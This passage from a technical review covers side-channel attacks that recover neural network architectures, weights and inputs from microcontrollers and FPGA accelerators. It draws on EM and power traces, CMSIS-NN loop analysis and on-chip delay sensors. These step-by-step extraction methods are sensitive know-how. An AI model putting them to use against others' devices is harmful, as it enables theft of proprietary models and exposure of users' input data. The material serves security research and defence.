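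Takatoi and colleagues say the attack needs "one or a few EM measurements", but each of their four traces averages 400 recordings. That is still a modest number for an attacker who can run the device repeatedly with the same input, even without knowing the input. A bigger limitation is that the paper shows one processed trace for each function, which is little evidence for the claim that the shape stays the same for any input.

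They also smoothed the traces with different windows: 4,000 samples for sigmoid and tanh, 2,000 for ReLU and 1,000 for softmax. A real attacker would not know which window to choose and would have to try several. The different windows don't affect the comparison between sigmoid and tanh, which had the same one, and ReLU and softmax are easy to recognise by their length.

The attacker in this experiment knew that the function was one of four. Takatoi and colleagues expect newer functions such as leaky ReLU to be harder to identify. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. For positive inputs it gives the same output as ReLU and may run the same instructions, so the attacker would need to record some runs in which the function receives a negative number. The shape of the trace might also identify functions that a programmer has padded to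 take equal time, although Takatoi and colleagues left this for future work.

### Lookup tables in CMSIS-NN

All the measurements so far concern floating-point code that calculates its activation functions directly. CMSIS-NN, Arm's library for Cortex-M processors, uses 8-bit and 16-bit integers and avoids exponentials because, as Lai and colleagues explain, they are slow to compute on such processors. It instead looks up sigmoid and tanh in tables of precomputed values for inputs from −8 to 8, a range beyond which both functions are nearly flat.

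The source code that Arm (2018) published for the 8-bit version is short enough to follow step by step. The routine receives all the values of a layer at once and selects either the sigmoid table or the tanh table. It then repeats the same steps for each value:

1. Read the value from memory.
2. Shift its bits to the right by a fixed number of places.
3. Use the result as a position in the table and read the entry there.
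4. Write the entry over the original value.

No step depends on the value's size or sign, so the main causes of input-dependent timing are gone. Sigmoid and tanh run through the same loop and differ only in the table they read, so an observer who times this routine should find no useful difference between them. Choosing the table might take a slightly different time for each function, but the program does this only once per layer.

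This conclusion comes from the code, not from measurements on a chip. Small timing differences could remain because memory read time can depend on the address. Tyvodar and colleagues mention that flash memory may have minor effects of this kind on the Cortex-M4, even though that processor has no conventional cache.

The table hides less about the rest of the network. The loop runs once for every value in the layer, so its duration is proportional to the number of neurons, or to the output size in a convolutional layer. An observer who has profiled the library could use that duration as another measurement of the layer's size.

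ReLU also remains distinguishable from the other two. Lai and colleagues compute it without branches, on several numbers at a time, by turning each number's sign bit into a mask that sets negative numbers to zero. In their test network, ReLU took 0.4 milliseconds in total on a Cortex-M7 at 216 MHz. If it followed each of the three convolutional layers, it processed 45,056 values at about two clock cycles each. The table routine handles one value at a time and accesses memory three times for each, so it should take noticeably longer.

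An attacker might still distinguish sigmoid from tanh by the power drawn during the lookup. Tanh returns a negative number for every negative input, while sigmoid never returns one, and small negative numbers are mostly 1 bits in the usual integer format. The two tables therefore put different bit patterns on the chip's wiring. Detecting this difference would probably take a statistical comparison of many traces with known inputs, as in correlation power analysis, rather than a single timing measurement.

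The code in a product depends on its age. Arm's *CMSIS-NN Version 3.1.0* documentation lists the 8-bit table routine. According to Arm's *Revision History*, version 4.0.0 removed all operators that do not follow the number format of TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, Google's software for running networks on small chips. Arm's current *Activation Functions* list includes a table lookup for sigmoid and tanh only in 16-bit form. A newer device that uses an 8-bit sigmoid must get it elsewhere, and an observer would have to examine that code's timing separately.

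### From running time to weights and inputs

When an activation function's running time depends on its input, the timing can reveal more than which function it is. Maji and colleagues used such timing differences to recover weights and inputs on three chips without floating-point units: the ATmega328P, a Cortex-M0+ and a custom chip with a RISC-V processor. They located each operation by its peaks in the power trace and measured how long it took, with the chips' peripherals inactive.

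Their method for recovering weights relies on ReLU taking longer for negative numbers than for positive ones. The attacker sets all of the network's inputs to zero except one, and raises that input from 0 to 255. If the neuron's total changes sign, the ReLU's running time changes. In one of their examples, a neuron has a bias of 108 and a weight of −3, so its total is 108 − 3x, which reaches zero when the input x is 36. For another of its weights, −1, the total reaches zero when the input is 108.

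The attacker sees only the input values at which the timing changes, and each of these gives the ratio between the bias and one weight. In a network with small integer weights, such as this one, the full set of ratios can be enough to determine the bias and then the weights. If a weight has the same sign as the bias, varying its input alone never changes the sign of the total, so the attacker uses another input to move the total to the other side of zero and repeats the search.

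For floating-point networks, the attacker also needs to time the multiplications. On the ATmega328P, a multiplication's duration depends on the significant digits of both numbers. Maji and colleagues timed multiplications of 128 possible weights by 128 possible inputs and found that no two weights had the same pattern of times. Comparing an unknown weight's times with these measurements gives its leading digits, and the timing of ReLU gives its sign and relative size. On a two-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, they recovered floating-point weights to within 1% and integer weights exactly.

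ReLU is the hardest activation function for this attack because its running time reveals only the sign of its input. The running time of sigmoid or tanh varies with the input's value, which gives the attacker more information. The attack doesn't work on the compiled ReLU on the Cortex-M4 or the masked version in CMSIS-NN, because their running times don't depend on the sign. The results therefore apply mainly to simple C code on chips without a floating-point unit, and even there a programmer can remove the timing difference.

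An attacker can recover the network's inputs in a similar way, with the roles of weight and input exchanged. The multiplication times reveal an input's significant digits, and the conversion routine's repeated doublings reveal its size. Maji and colleagues recovered images this way on the ATmega328P. This was much harder on the other two chips, where the conversion takes almost the same time for every number. Some programs also divide each input by 255 before using it, and on the ATmega328P each 1 bit in the result appears as a double peak in the power trace. The RISC-V chip has a hardware divider that always takes 32 cycles, which removes this leak.

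Programs that skip multiplications by zero to save time and energy leak inputs more directly. An observer who detects a skipped multiplication learns that one of the two numbers was zero. In images of handwritten digits, the background consists of zeros, so the pattern of skipped multiplications gives a reasonable outline of the digit. The method doesn't work for general images, because few of their pixels are exactly zero.

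Zero-skipping would also interfere with counting a network's neurons and layers. A neuron with 200 inputs would perform fewer than 200 multiplications whenever some inputs are zero, and layers that follow a ReLU receive many zeros. The observer could run the network on many inputs and use the highest count for each layer. That count could still be too low, because a weight of exactly zero removes its multiplication from every run.

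## How are the sizes of a convolutional network read from a trace?

A fully connected layer has two sizes to find, the number of inputs and the number of neurons. A convolutional layer has several more. Its input is divided into channels, such as the red, green and blue images of a colour photograph. Each filter is a block of weights that covers a window of K by K pixels in every channel and produces one output channel. A layer with 32 filters therefore gives the next layer 32 channels. The designer also chooses a stride, the number of pixels the window moves at each step, and may add padding, a border of zeros that keeps the output from shrinking.

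The processor works through these dimensions in nested loops, as it does with neurons. An observer who knows the order of the loops can match them to the repetitions in a trace. Anyone can look up the loops used in Arm's CMSIS-NN library.

### The loops of a convolution in CMSIS-NN

The library turns a convolution into a matrix multiplication. For each position of the window, it copies the patch of input under the window into a column of a buffer, a step called im2col (image to column). Neighbouring patches overlap, so copying all of them at once would take a lot of memory. Lai and colleagues estimate that their test network would need about 332 KB that way, too much for their board. The library therefore copies only two patches, multiplies them by all the filters, and then moves on to the next two. With this change the network needs about 133 KB. The loops look roughly like this:

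```
for each pair of output positions
    copy the two input patches into the buffer
    for each pair of filters
        for each input value in the patch
            multiply and add, for 2 patches × 2 filters
```

The innermost loop builds up four output values at once, again with two MACs per instruction.

The test network classifies 32 by 32 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Its first layer has 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and padding keeps the output at 32 by 32. The window therefore has 1,024 positions, and a patch contains 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 values. The layer's loops would appear in a trace as three levels of repetition:

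| Repetition | Loop | Count in the first layer | Size it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | Pairs of output positions | 512 | Output height × width |
| Middle | Pairs of filters | 16 | Number of filters |
| Shortest | Values in a patch | 75 | K² × input channels |

The longest repetition begins with the copying, which involves no multiplications and should look different from the rest.

The longer a level lasts, the easier it is to see in the trace. The layer took 31.4 milliseconds on a Cortex-M7 at 216 MHz, so each of the 512 repetitions lasted about 61 microseconds, and each pass over a pair of filters lasted at most 3.8 microseconds. An oscilloscope taking 500 million samples a second would record about 30,000 points per repetition, up to 1,900 per pass, and only about six per MAC. An observer should therefore be able to count positions and filters more easily than the values in a patch,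 and may have to estimate the patch size from how long a pass over two filters takes.

An observer could count the 512 repetitions automatically with template matching, which Maji and colleagues suggest for refining the identification of operations. The observer cuts out one repetition, slides it along the trace and marks each point where the two match closely.

Padding may also be visible in the trace. At the edge of the image, the library has no pixels to copy and writes zeros into the buffer instead, so the copying step could look slightly different there. That difference would recur once per output row and reveal the output's width.

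### Convolution, pooling and fully connected layers

A fully connected layer uses each weight only once, so it appears in the trace as a single run of equal passes, without the repeated copying of patches. A convolutional layer's pattern repeats far more often, and the layer usually takes much longer to run.

In the test network, the three convolutional layers take about 97 of the 99.1 milliseconds. A complete trace would show them as stretches of about 31, 43 and 23 milliseconds, followed by pooling layers of 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2 milliseconds respectively, with a fully connected layer of 0.1 milliseconds at the end. The boundaries between layers should be easier to find than in a perceptron, where neighbouring layers consist of the same operations. If no pooling layer separates two convolutional layers, the observer can look for a change in the length of the repetitions.

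Pooling layers have no weights to multiply by. Max pooling compares values, while average pooling adds them up and divides the sum. Batina and colleagues consider the two easy to tell apart because max pooling consists of conditional instructions that replace the current maximum whenever a value is larger. They also point out that an attacker can simply guess max pooling, since most convolutional networks use it.

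CMSIS-NN pools in two stages, first along the width of the image and then along its height. The second stage reuses the results of the first, which made pooling 4.5 times as fast as processing each window separately. For a 32 by 32 input that shrinks to 16 by 16, the first stage works through 32 rows and the second produces 16, so the layer should appear in the trace as two parts of unequal length.

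The run time of a pooling layer is nearly proportional to its output size. The three pooling layers produce 8,192, 2,048 and 1,024 values, and their run times have the same ratio of 8 to 2 to 1. Each output value takes about 42 clock cycles, so an observer who has profiled the library can calculate the output size from the run time.

The size of a pooling layer's output does not determine the size of its window. A 2 by 2 window and a 3 by 3 window both halve the image's width and height if they move two pixels at a time, but the 2 by 2 window needs fewer comparisons and less time for each output value. Lai and colleagues count nine operations for each output value, which fits the 3 by 3 window.

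### From duration to the number of MACs

The number of MACs in an ordinary convolutional layer is

MACs = H_out × W_out × K² × C_in × C_out

where H_out and W_out are the height and width of the output, C_in is the number of input channels and C_out is the number of filters. The count includes multiplications by padding zeros, which CMSIS-NN performs like any others. The first layer of the test network has 32 × 32 × 25 × 3 × 32 = 2,457,600 MACs.

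Nguyen, Moëllic and Blayac (2023), in *Evaluation of Convolution Primitives for Embedded Neural Networks on 32-bit Microcontrollers*, measured how closely running time and energy follow the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). They ran single layers on a Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz, changing one size at a time and averaging 50 runs. Kernels ranged from 1 by 1 to 11 by 11, and inputs from 8 to 32 pixels wide. In code that performed one MAC at a time, both running time and energy increased linearly with the number of MACs, with fit scores of 0.995 for time and 0.999 for energy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

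The number of MACs predicted energy less well, with a score of 0.932, when the code used the library's copying method and paired multiplications. Running time still predicted energy with a score of 0.999. This optimised code was faster for every layer, but by varying amounts. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how often the code can reuse a value it has already loaded from memory.

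The run times that Lai and colleagues give for their test network show how large the effect can be:

| Layer | MACs | Run time | Clock cycles per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2,457,600 | 31.4 ms | 2.8 |
| Second convolution | 6,553,600 | 42.8 ms | 1.4 |
| Third convolution | 3,276,800 | 22.6 ms | 1.5 |
| Fully connected | 10,240 | 0.1 ms | 1 to 3 |

The convolution times include ReLU, which adds very little.

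A MAC in the first layer takes about twice as long as one in the second, probably in part because each output value needs some fixed work, such as loading the bias and storing the result. The first layer spreads that work over 75 MACs and the second over 800. Copying patches with only three channels is probably also less efficient, because the library stores all the channels of a pixel together and can copy longer runs faster.

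An observer who ignored this difference would infer nearly twice as many filters as the first layer has. Applying the second layer's 1.4 cycles per MAC to the first layer's duration gives about 4.8 million MACs, which would mean 63 filters instead of 32 with a 5 by 5 kernel.

The software's settings matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues timed one convolution at 1.26 seconds without compiler optimisation or paired multiplications, and at 0.11 seconds with both. They also found that running time is inversely proportional to the clock frequency. To convert durations into MACs, an observer therefore needs the clock frequency and measurements from the same library, compiled in the same way. An observer who counts repetitions instead needs to know how the loops are structured, but not how fast they run.

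### Rival layers with the same duration

Even an exact number of MACs leaves the individual sizes open. Suppose the observer knows that the first layer has three input channels and a 32 by 32 output. Dividing 2,457,600 by 32 × 32 × 3 leaves K² × C_out = 800. A 5 by 5 kernel with 32 filters fits, but a 3 by 3 kernel with 88 filters gives 792, which is only 1% less. With 89 filters the result is 801. If the stride and padding are also unknown, there are more candidates:

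| Possible first layer | MACs | Pairs of positions | Pairs of filters | Values in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, 32 filters (the real one) | 2,457,600 | 512 | 16 | 75 |
| 3×3, 88 filters | 2,433,024 | 512 | 44 | 27 |
| 1×1, 800 filters | 2,457,600 | 512 | 400 | 3 |
| 5×5, stride 2, 128 filters | 2,457,600 | 128 | 64 | 75 |
| 5×5, no padding, 42 filters | 2,469,600 | 392 | 21 | 75 |

These figures are arithmetic from the formula and the loops, and they assume the same time per MAC for every candidate.

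The last three columns show how counting repetitions narrows down the candidate layers. The number of longest repetitions rules out the layer with stride 2 and the one without padding. The number of filter pairs within a single repetition then rules out the 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 kernels. Neither step needs precise timing, since counts of 16 and 44 are hard to confuse if the passes are visible at all.

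If the passes over filters cannot be told apart in the trace, the copying step may still distinguish the candidates. The library copies 150 values before performing 4,800 MACs for the 5 by 5 kernel, but only 54 values before 4,752 MACs for the 3 by 3 kernel with 88 filters. The two repetitions would last about equally long, but the one for the 3 by 3 kernel would begin with a much shorter copying phase.

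Other kinds of convolution follow different formulas. A grouped convolution divides the channels into G groups and connects each filter to only one group, which divides the number of MACs by G. With two groups and 64 filters, the second layer of the test network would need the same number of MACs as it does now. In the code that Nguyen and colleagues wrote for grouped convolutions, the library's procedure runs once per group, so this layer's pattern would appear twice, with patches half as long.

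A depthwise separable convolution first filters each channel separately and then combines the channels with 1 by 1 kernels. Replacing the second layer with one would reduce its MACs from 6,553,600 to 466,944. An observer who mistook this layer for a standard convolution would calculate sizes that are far too small.

### Matching one layer to the next

As in a perceptron, the sizes of neighbouring layers must match. This constraint is easiest to use when the observer can count repetitions. The first layer has 32 filters, so the second must have 32 input channels. If the second layer's patches contain 800 values, its kernel covers 800 / 32 = 25 pixels, which makes it 5 by 5. The second layer's filter count then gives the third layer's number of input channels.

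Matching is less decisive when only durations are available. Suppose the observer has correctly converted the test network's durations into numbers of MACs and knows the output size of every layer. If all three kernels were 3 by 3, the convolutional layers would need about 89, 32 and 178 filters to match those numbers. The final pooling layer produces 4 by 4 images, so the fully connected layer would have 4 × 4 × 178 = 2,848 inputs. With ten outputs, it would need 28,480 MACs, nearly three times the actual 10,240. Even a rough measurement of that layer's duration should rule out this combination of kernel sizes.

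But another combination passes the same test. The real network has 5 by 5 kernels in all three layers, with 32, 32 and 64 filters. A network with kernels of 3 by 3, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5, and with 89, 32 and 64 filters, matches its number of MACs in every layer to within about 0.13%. No realistic measurement of duration would distinguish the two networks, but counting the filter pairs in just the first layer would.

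Design conventions also favour the real network. Designers usually choose round numbers of filters, often powers of two, and tend to keep the same kernel size across similar layers, so a layer with 89 filters would be odd. These habits do not apply to every product, because a program that searches automatically for small, efficient networks may settle on sizes that no person would pick. Also, 88 filters would not look especially strange to anyone who expects multiples of eight.

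The same reasoning helps with pooling. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) used it to recover LeNet, an early network for recognising digits, on a chip that performs multiplications inside its memory. The hardware is very different from a microcontroller, but the method depends only on the sizes of the layers. A convolution's input size follows from its output size:

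input side = (output side − 1) × stride + K − 2 × padding

In LeNet, the first convolution produces 28 by 28 images, and the second has a 5 by 5 kernel and a 10 by 10 output. The attack tried different strides and amounts of padding for the second convolution and kept those whose input size divides 28 evenly. Two combinations in its list passed. With a stride of 1 and no padding, the input is 14 by 14, so pooling halved the image's width and height. With a stride of 3 and a padding of 2, the input is 28 by 28, so there was no pooling. An observer who sees a pooling layer in the trace can discard the second option.

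If a fully connected layer follows the pooling layer, dividing its number of inputs by the number of channels gives the number of pixels in each pooled image. In the CIFAR-10 network, the fully connected layer has 1,024 inputs from 64 channels, or 16 from each, so the last pooling layer produced 4 by 4 images. The convolution before it produced 8 by 8 images, so pooling again halved each side. In both cases, the calculation gives only how much the image shrank, so it would not reveal that the CIFAR-10 network pools over 3 by 3 windows instead of 2 by 2.

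Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the values between other layers to speed up training, does not appear in the trace. NNoM, the open-source deployment library that Nguyen and colleagues used, merges it into the weights of the preceding convolution before the network reaches the chip. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the designer trained with it, but a copy of the network gives the same outputs without it.

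### Published attacks on convolutional networks

Batina and colleagues attacked the same seven-layer CIFAR-10 network on a Cortex-M3 and recovered its weights by correlation. The correct weight stood out after about 50,000 traces when the chip stored the product as a full integer, and after about 10,000 when it converted the product to 8 bits. The original network classified 78.47% of images correctly and the reconstructed one 78.11%.

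The reconstruction by Batina and colleagues is much better evidence for reading weights than for reading sizes. They explain how to tell max pooling from average pooling, and refer to their earlier methods for ReLU and the fully connected layer. They do not explain how to find the kernel size, number of filters, stride or padding. The network came from the paper by Lai and colleagues, which lists all its dimensions, and the reconstruction would have been just as accurate if the attackers had taken the sizes from that paper. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, also note that Batina and colleagues do not discuss how the differences between convolutional networks and perceptrons affect the leakage.

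The processor differs too. Nguyen and colleagues name the Cortex-M4 and M7 as chips on which the library can use instructions for paired multiplications. The Cortex-M3 lacks these instructions, so the library probably ran simpler loops there. The repetitions in the M3's traces may therefore not match those of a newer chip.

The most direct evidence comes from *Like an Open Book?* (Joud, Moellic and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the group that criticised this gap. They present what they call the first method for reading the architecture of both perceptrons and convolutional networks on a Cortex-M7. It relies only on recognising patterns in an electromagnetic trace, without the statistics needed to extract weights. They interpret the patterns using an analysis of CMSIS-NN and knowledge of how people usually design networks. They acknowledge a "few challenging cases" but rate the attack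 as relatively simple compared with extracting the weights. Gharbi (2024), announcing a talk by Joud on this research, describes the setting as a restrictive black box and the targets as quantised models, which store numbers with reduced precision.

That conclusion fits the structure of the library, where most sizes correspond to loops that run for microseconds. It also fits the arithmetic above, where durations don't determine every size and design conventions help determine the rest.

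The group's 2022 experiments give an idea of suitable recording conditions, although they concerned weights. Joud and colleagues recorded a Cortex-M7 without opening its package. They ran it at 25 MHz, averaged 50 runs for each trace and used their own programs instead of a library. A product running at 216 MHz would go through the same loops almost nine times as fast. Even at that speed, the loop over filter pairs in the CIFAR-10 network's first layer would repeat only about 260,000 times a second, so an observer could count the filters without resolving individual clock cycles.

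## What does an FPGA accelerator that runs one layer at a time reveal?

A microcontroller computes neurons and filters one at a time, so an observer can count them, but an accelerator on an FPGA computes several in the same clock cycle. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2023) attacked one such accelerator, NVDLA, an open-source design from Nvidia. The smallest version of NVDLA sends the same input values to eight multiplying units at once, and each unit applies the weights of a different filter. One repetition in the trace therefore covers eight filters, or eight neurons of a fully connected layer.

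The accelerator processes larger layers in batches of eight filters, so timing doesn't reveal a layer's exact size. Layers with 17 and 24 filters both need three batches, so they take about the same time. On an accelerator with 64 parallel units, every layer of up to 64 filters would need only one batch.

Layers are easier to tell apart here than on a microcontroller. NVDLA is a layer-by-layer accelerator, which reuses the same compute units for each layer in turn. (A dataflow accelerator gives each layer its own hardware and produces quite different traces.) In *Stealing Neural Network Structure Through Remote FPGA Side-Channel Analysis*, Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues (2021) explain that before each layer, the accelerator waits for a processor to pass the layer's settings and weights to memory, and that it usually draws less power during this wait. A trace therefore alternates between busy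 and quiet stretches, with one busy stretch for each layer. By contrast, when Batina and colleagues studied a perceptron on a microcontroller, they could count the neurons but could barely see the layer boundaries.

The quiet stretches can be much longer than the busy ones. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a four-layer network took about half a second to run, but each layer kept the accelerator busy for only a few microseconds.

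### How a delay sensor works

Gupta and colleagues recorded their traces with an oscilloscope, but someone who controls part of a shared FPGA doesn't need one. The users' circuits are logically separate, but the same wiring supplies all of them with power. A delay sensor, which the attacker builds from ordinary FPGA logic, tracks changes in that supply voltage. The usual type is a time-to-digital converter, which works as follows:

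1. The accelerator starts a layer and draws more current.
2. The supply wiring has some resistance and inductance, so the extra current slightly lowers the voltage in the surrounding logic.
3. Logic switches more slowly at a lower voltage.
4. The sensor sends a signal into a chain of identical logic stages. After a fixed time, a register at each stage stores whether the signal has arrived.
5. The sensor counts the stages that the signal has reached. A lower count means a lower voltage, and therefore a busier accelerator.

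*Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) puts the delay of each stage at 5 to 25 picoseconds, depending on the FPGA. For example, if the signal travels for 2,000 picoseconds and each stage takes 20, a 1% slowdown in the logic puts the signal about 20 picoseconds behind, so it reaches one stage fewer.

Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) describe a typical design in *DeepStrike*. The signal passes through four slower logic elements and then a chain of 128 stages. The slower elements lengthen the signal's path, so a change in voltage shifts the count by more stages. One clock launches the signal and another, slightly offset, triggers the registers. Luo and colleagues adjusted the offset until the signal reached about 90 of the 128 stages at normal voltage, so the count could rise or fall. The clocks run at 200 MHz, or one cycle every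 5 nanoseconds.

Zhang and colleagues used another kind of sensor, the ring oscillator, which is a loop of an odd number of inverters. Its output keeps switching between 0 and 1, and a counter records how often. The oscillator slows down when the voltage drops. Moini and colleagues point out that it needs a long measurement to give a precise result, which makes it unsuitable for very brief changes. This matters less for an attacker who only wants to recognise whole layers. A bigger obstacle is that cloud providers can detect such loops automatically, and Luo and colleagues assume that they reject any circuit that contains one. A check for loops would not catch a delay line, because it has none.

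These sensors make a probe unnecessary, but the attacker still has to get a circuit onto the victim's FPGA. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) note in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* that Amazon still gives each cloud FPGA to one customer at a time, so nobody can yet carry out this attack there as described. Zhang and colleagues looked for a cloud service with shared FPGAs in 2021 and found none. A more immediate possibility, which Moini and colleagues mention, is a hidden sensor in a ready-made circuit block from an outside supplier. They used delay sensors to recover a network's input images.

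### Layer patterns that are visible by eye

Luo and colleagues built their sensor to determine when to inject faults into a network, but they first tested whether it could distinguish the layers. They ran a max pooling layer, a 3 by 3 convolution and a 1 by 1 convolution in sequence. Between layers, the reading stayed near 90, its value at normal voltage. It fluctuated during all three layers, but much more during the convolutions than during pooling. This fits the work involved, since max pooling only compares numbers, while a convolution uses many multipliers.

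The traces show clear stalls between layers, so an observer could count the layers without knowing anything about the network. Identifying their types is harder. Luo and colleagues knew which layers they were running and published an example trace of one three-layer sequence. They propose building a library of patterns for different layer types and sizes, but this experiment doesn't test how well such a library would identify an unknown network.

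Luo and colleagues' sensor can also detect when the network starts. A small circuit monitors the output bits of five of the sensor's 128 stages and is not triggered by small fluctuations while the accelerator is idle. When enough of the five bits change, the circuit indicates that the first layer has begun, so the attacker needs no signal from the victim. They demonstrated this with the same three layers.

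### Reading matrix sizes on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator

The stalls are a less reliable guide when the accelerator divides a layer into several jobs. Tian, Moini and colleagues (2021) studied such a design in *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open-source design that resembles a small processor, with instructions for loading data, multiplying matrices, doing other arithmetic and storing results. Its software translates a network into groups of these instructions, and a single layer may need many groups.

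Tian and colleagues ran two image classifiers on the VTA. The accelerator computed 16 of ResNet-18's 18 layers in 307 instruction groups, and 26 of MobileNet's 28 layers in 210 groups. The adjacent processor handled the remaining layers. An attacker who counted each of ResNet-18's 307 bursts as a layer would overcount the accelerator's layers by a factor of about 19 and miss the two that ran on the processor. The attacker therefore has to work out which groups belong to the same layer.

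The sensor had 256 stages and took 24 million readings a second. Tian and colleagues began with short test programs that each ran one type of instruction, and found that loading and storing, addition, and matrix multiplication produce clearly different traces. They then varied the sizes in the matrix multiplication and found a separate feature of the trace for each one:

| Size of the multiplication | Feature of the trace |
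|---|---|
| Number of input channels | Number of peaks |
| Number of output channels | Time between neighbouring valleys |
| Number of inputs processed together | Depth from peak to valley |

The time between valleys increased linearly with the number of output channels, which ranged from 4 to 16. An attacker could use this relationship to estimate sizes that were not measured. However, these tests ran with the VTA's parallel execution of instructions switched off.

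Tian and colleagues switched on parallel execution and recorded traces from the start of four convolutional layers in ResNet-18. The average depth from peak to valley rises from 4.72 sensor stages in the layer with 64 filters to 13.30 in the layer with 512. But the layers with 64 and 128 filters differ by only 0.35 stages, so depth alone would separate them poorly. The spacing and number of peaks provide additional evidence.

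Each published trace is an average of 50 recordings, each triggered at the start of an instruction group. Tian and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to observe 50 runs of the network for each group, or 15,350 runs for all 307 groups in ResNet-18. Changing the input values had little effect on the traces, so the runs don't need the same input and the attacker could record the victim's normal work. A clear voltage drop at the start of each computation could replace the trigger, but the attacker would also have to keep track of which group the computation belonged to.

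Tian and colleagues already knew both networks, compared their traces by eye, and reported no success rate. The experiment is good evidence that the sensor can distinguish different matrix sizes and two known networks, but weaker evidence that an attacker could reconstruct an unfamiliar network from start to finish.

### Recognising layers with trained classifiers

Luo, Tian and their colleagues compared their traces by eye. Zhang and colleagues instead profiled known networks and trained classifiers to find the closest match, an approach Méndez Real and Salvador call a template attack.

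The researchers placed 20 ring oscillators next to the victim's network on a ZedBoard, a development board with an FPGA and an Arm processor, and added up their readings. One oscillator runs continuously, and the other 19 switch on when its readings show that a heavy computation has begun. The attacker therefore doesn't have to know when the network will start. Each run of the network gives more than 20,000 samples.

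One classifier then labels each part of the trace as a layer or a boundary, which also gives the number of layers. Another uses each segment's statistical features to identify it as a fully connected, convolutional or pooling layer. Others predict the activation function and the sizes that apply to that type of layer, such as the number of neurons or the kernel size, number of filters and stride. Zhang and colleagues also correct the results using rules about which layers are possible, such as that the stride can't be larger than the kernel.

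The method correctly identified over 90% of the layers and sizes in each of three networks: a multilayer perceptron, AlexNet and VGG16. The accuracy for VGG16, which has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, was 94.52%. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 5.4 trillion possible structures for VGG16, so the trace greatly reduces guesswork.

The 94.52% figure is the share of individual layer types and sizes identified correctly, not the chance of recovering the whole network. At that rate, an attacker who had to identify 60 of them would make about three errors. The attacker could find some of these by checking whether neighbouring layers fit together, and might be able to train a useful substitute even if a few errors remained.

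Zhang and colleagues report that the attack also worked when the test networks and training networks came from different families, which is a stronger result than identifying a network from a known list. But the training data must include the layers and sizes that the victim uses. A classifier that has learned only 32, 64 and 128 filters will assign a layer with 88 filters to one of those classes. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers usually choose from a small range of values, which makes the attack most suitable for conventional networks.

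They also claim that simple power analysis would fail here because the attacker sees neither inputs nor outputs. That is too broad, because Luo and colleagues recorded stalls that are visible without either. Zhang and colleagues also can't recover connections that skip layers, which are central to networks such as ResNet. A simple sequence of busy and quiet stretches doesn't show where each layer's data came from.

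### Reading NVDLA while Linux runs

Gupta and colleagues assumed that the attacker has physical access to the device. They put the smallest version of NVDLA and a processor running Linux on a SASEBO-GIII, an FPGA board made for side-channel measurements. The accelerator ran at 50 MHz and the processor at 100 MHz. An oscilloscope recorded the FPGA's supply voltage through an amplifier at 2 billion samples a second.

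Linux and the memory transfers added a lot of noise. Filtering out frequencies above 100 MHz made convolutional and fully connected layers clear. Pooling draws much less power and became clear only after a second filter removed frequencies below 35 MHz.

An observer can read the number of layers and their types by eye, though Gupta and colleagues give no accuracy figures for either. In recordings of about 5 milliseconds, each layer appears as one large peak among several smaller ones. They attribute the smaller peaks to Linux or to data transfers. Up close, a convolution shows separate, evenly spaced peaks, while a fully connected layer shows finer, continuous ones.

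A later version of the paper, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, includes a complete trace of the digit classifier LeNet with three distinct peaks. They attribute the peaks to convolutional or fully connected layers, and say that pooling and activation are not visible at this scale. But LeNet comes in several versions, and the one Luo and colleagues used has four layers with weights. If the network on NVDLA also had four, one is missing from the trace. The recording had only 2 million samples a second, so a very short layer could easily go undetected. Gupta and colleagues suggest using the peaks to decide where to record again at a higher rate.

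At the higher rate, most of the sizes in a convolutional layer are also visible:

- **Kernel size:** A larger kernel makes each peak wider and the whole layer longer.
- **Padding:** More padding adds peaks without changing their width.
- **Stride:** A larger stride shortens the layer, because the accelerator computes fewer positions.
- **Number of filters:** The number of batches gives a range, and the height of the trace in the last batch narrows it down, since more active units draw more power.

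For example, a layer with 20 filters runs in batches of 8, 8 and 4. The three batches show that it has between 17 and 24 filters, and the power drawn during the last batch shows that four units were active. The same method works for a fully connected layer. One with 500 neurons produced 62 long peaks and a shorter one for the last four neurons, giving 62 × 8 + 4 = 500.

When pooling, however, NVDLA produces one result per clock cycle regardless of the window size, so a 3 by 3 window takes no longer per result than a 2 by 2 window, but it draws more power. Max and average pooling take equally long and draw similar amounts of power, and Gupta and colleagues could not tell the two apart by eye in the power traces. Batina and colleagues had expected the two to be easy to distinguish on a microcontroller.

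Gupta and colleagues therefore trained convolutional networks to classify the traces. For the profiling data, they built small digit classifiers with one convolutional, one pooling and one fully connected layer, and varied the sizes. There were about 28 of these networks in 2023 and about 42 in 2025. The later version reports the following accuracies on new traces from the profiling networks and on traces from LeNet:

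| Property | Profiling networks | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution: kernel size | 100% | 100% |
| Convolution: padding | 100% | 99% |
| Convolution: stride | 99.6% | 98% |
| Number of filters or neurons in parallel | 100% | 100% |
| Kernel size and parallel filters together | 99.9% | 97% |
| Max or average pooling | 96.7% | 95% |
| Pooling: window size | 99.0% | 99% |
| Pooling: stride | 100% | 99% |

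The classifiers had few possible outputs. In the 2023 version, the kernel size classifier had three (3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7), so guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifier for parallel filters also had three, although a batch can contain one to eight filters. Both pooling classifiers had two. The combined test of kernel size and parallel filters is harder because its data came from 12 different networks.

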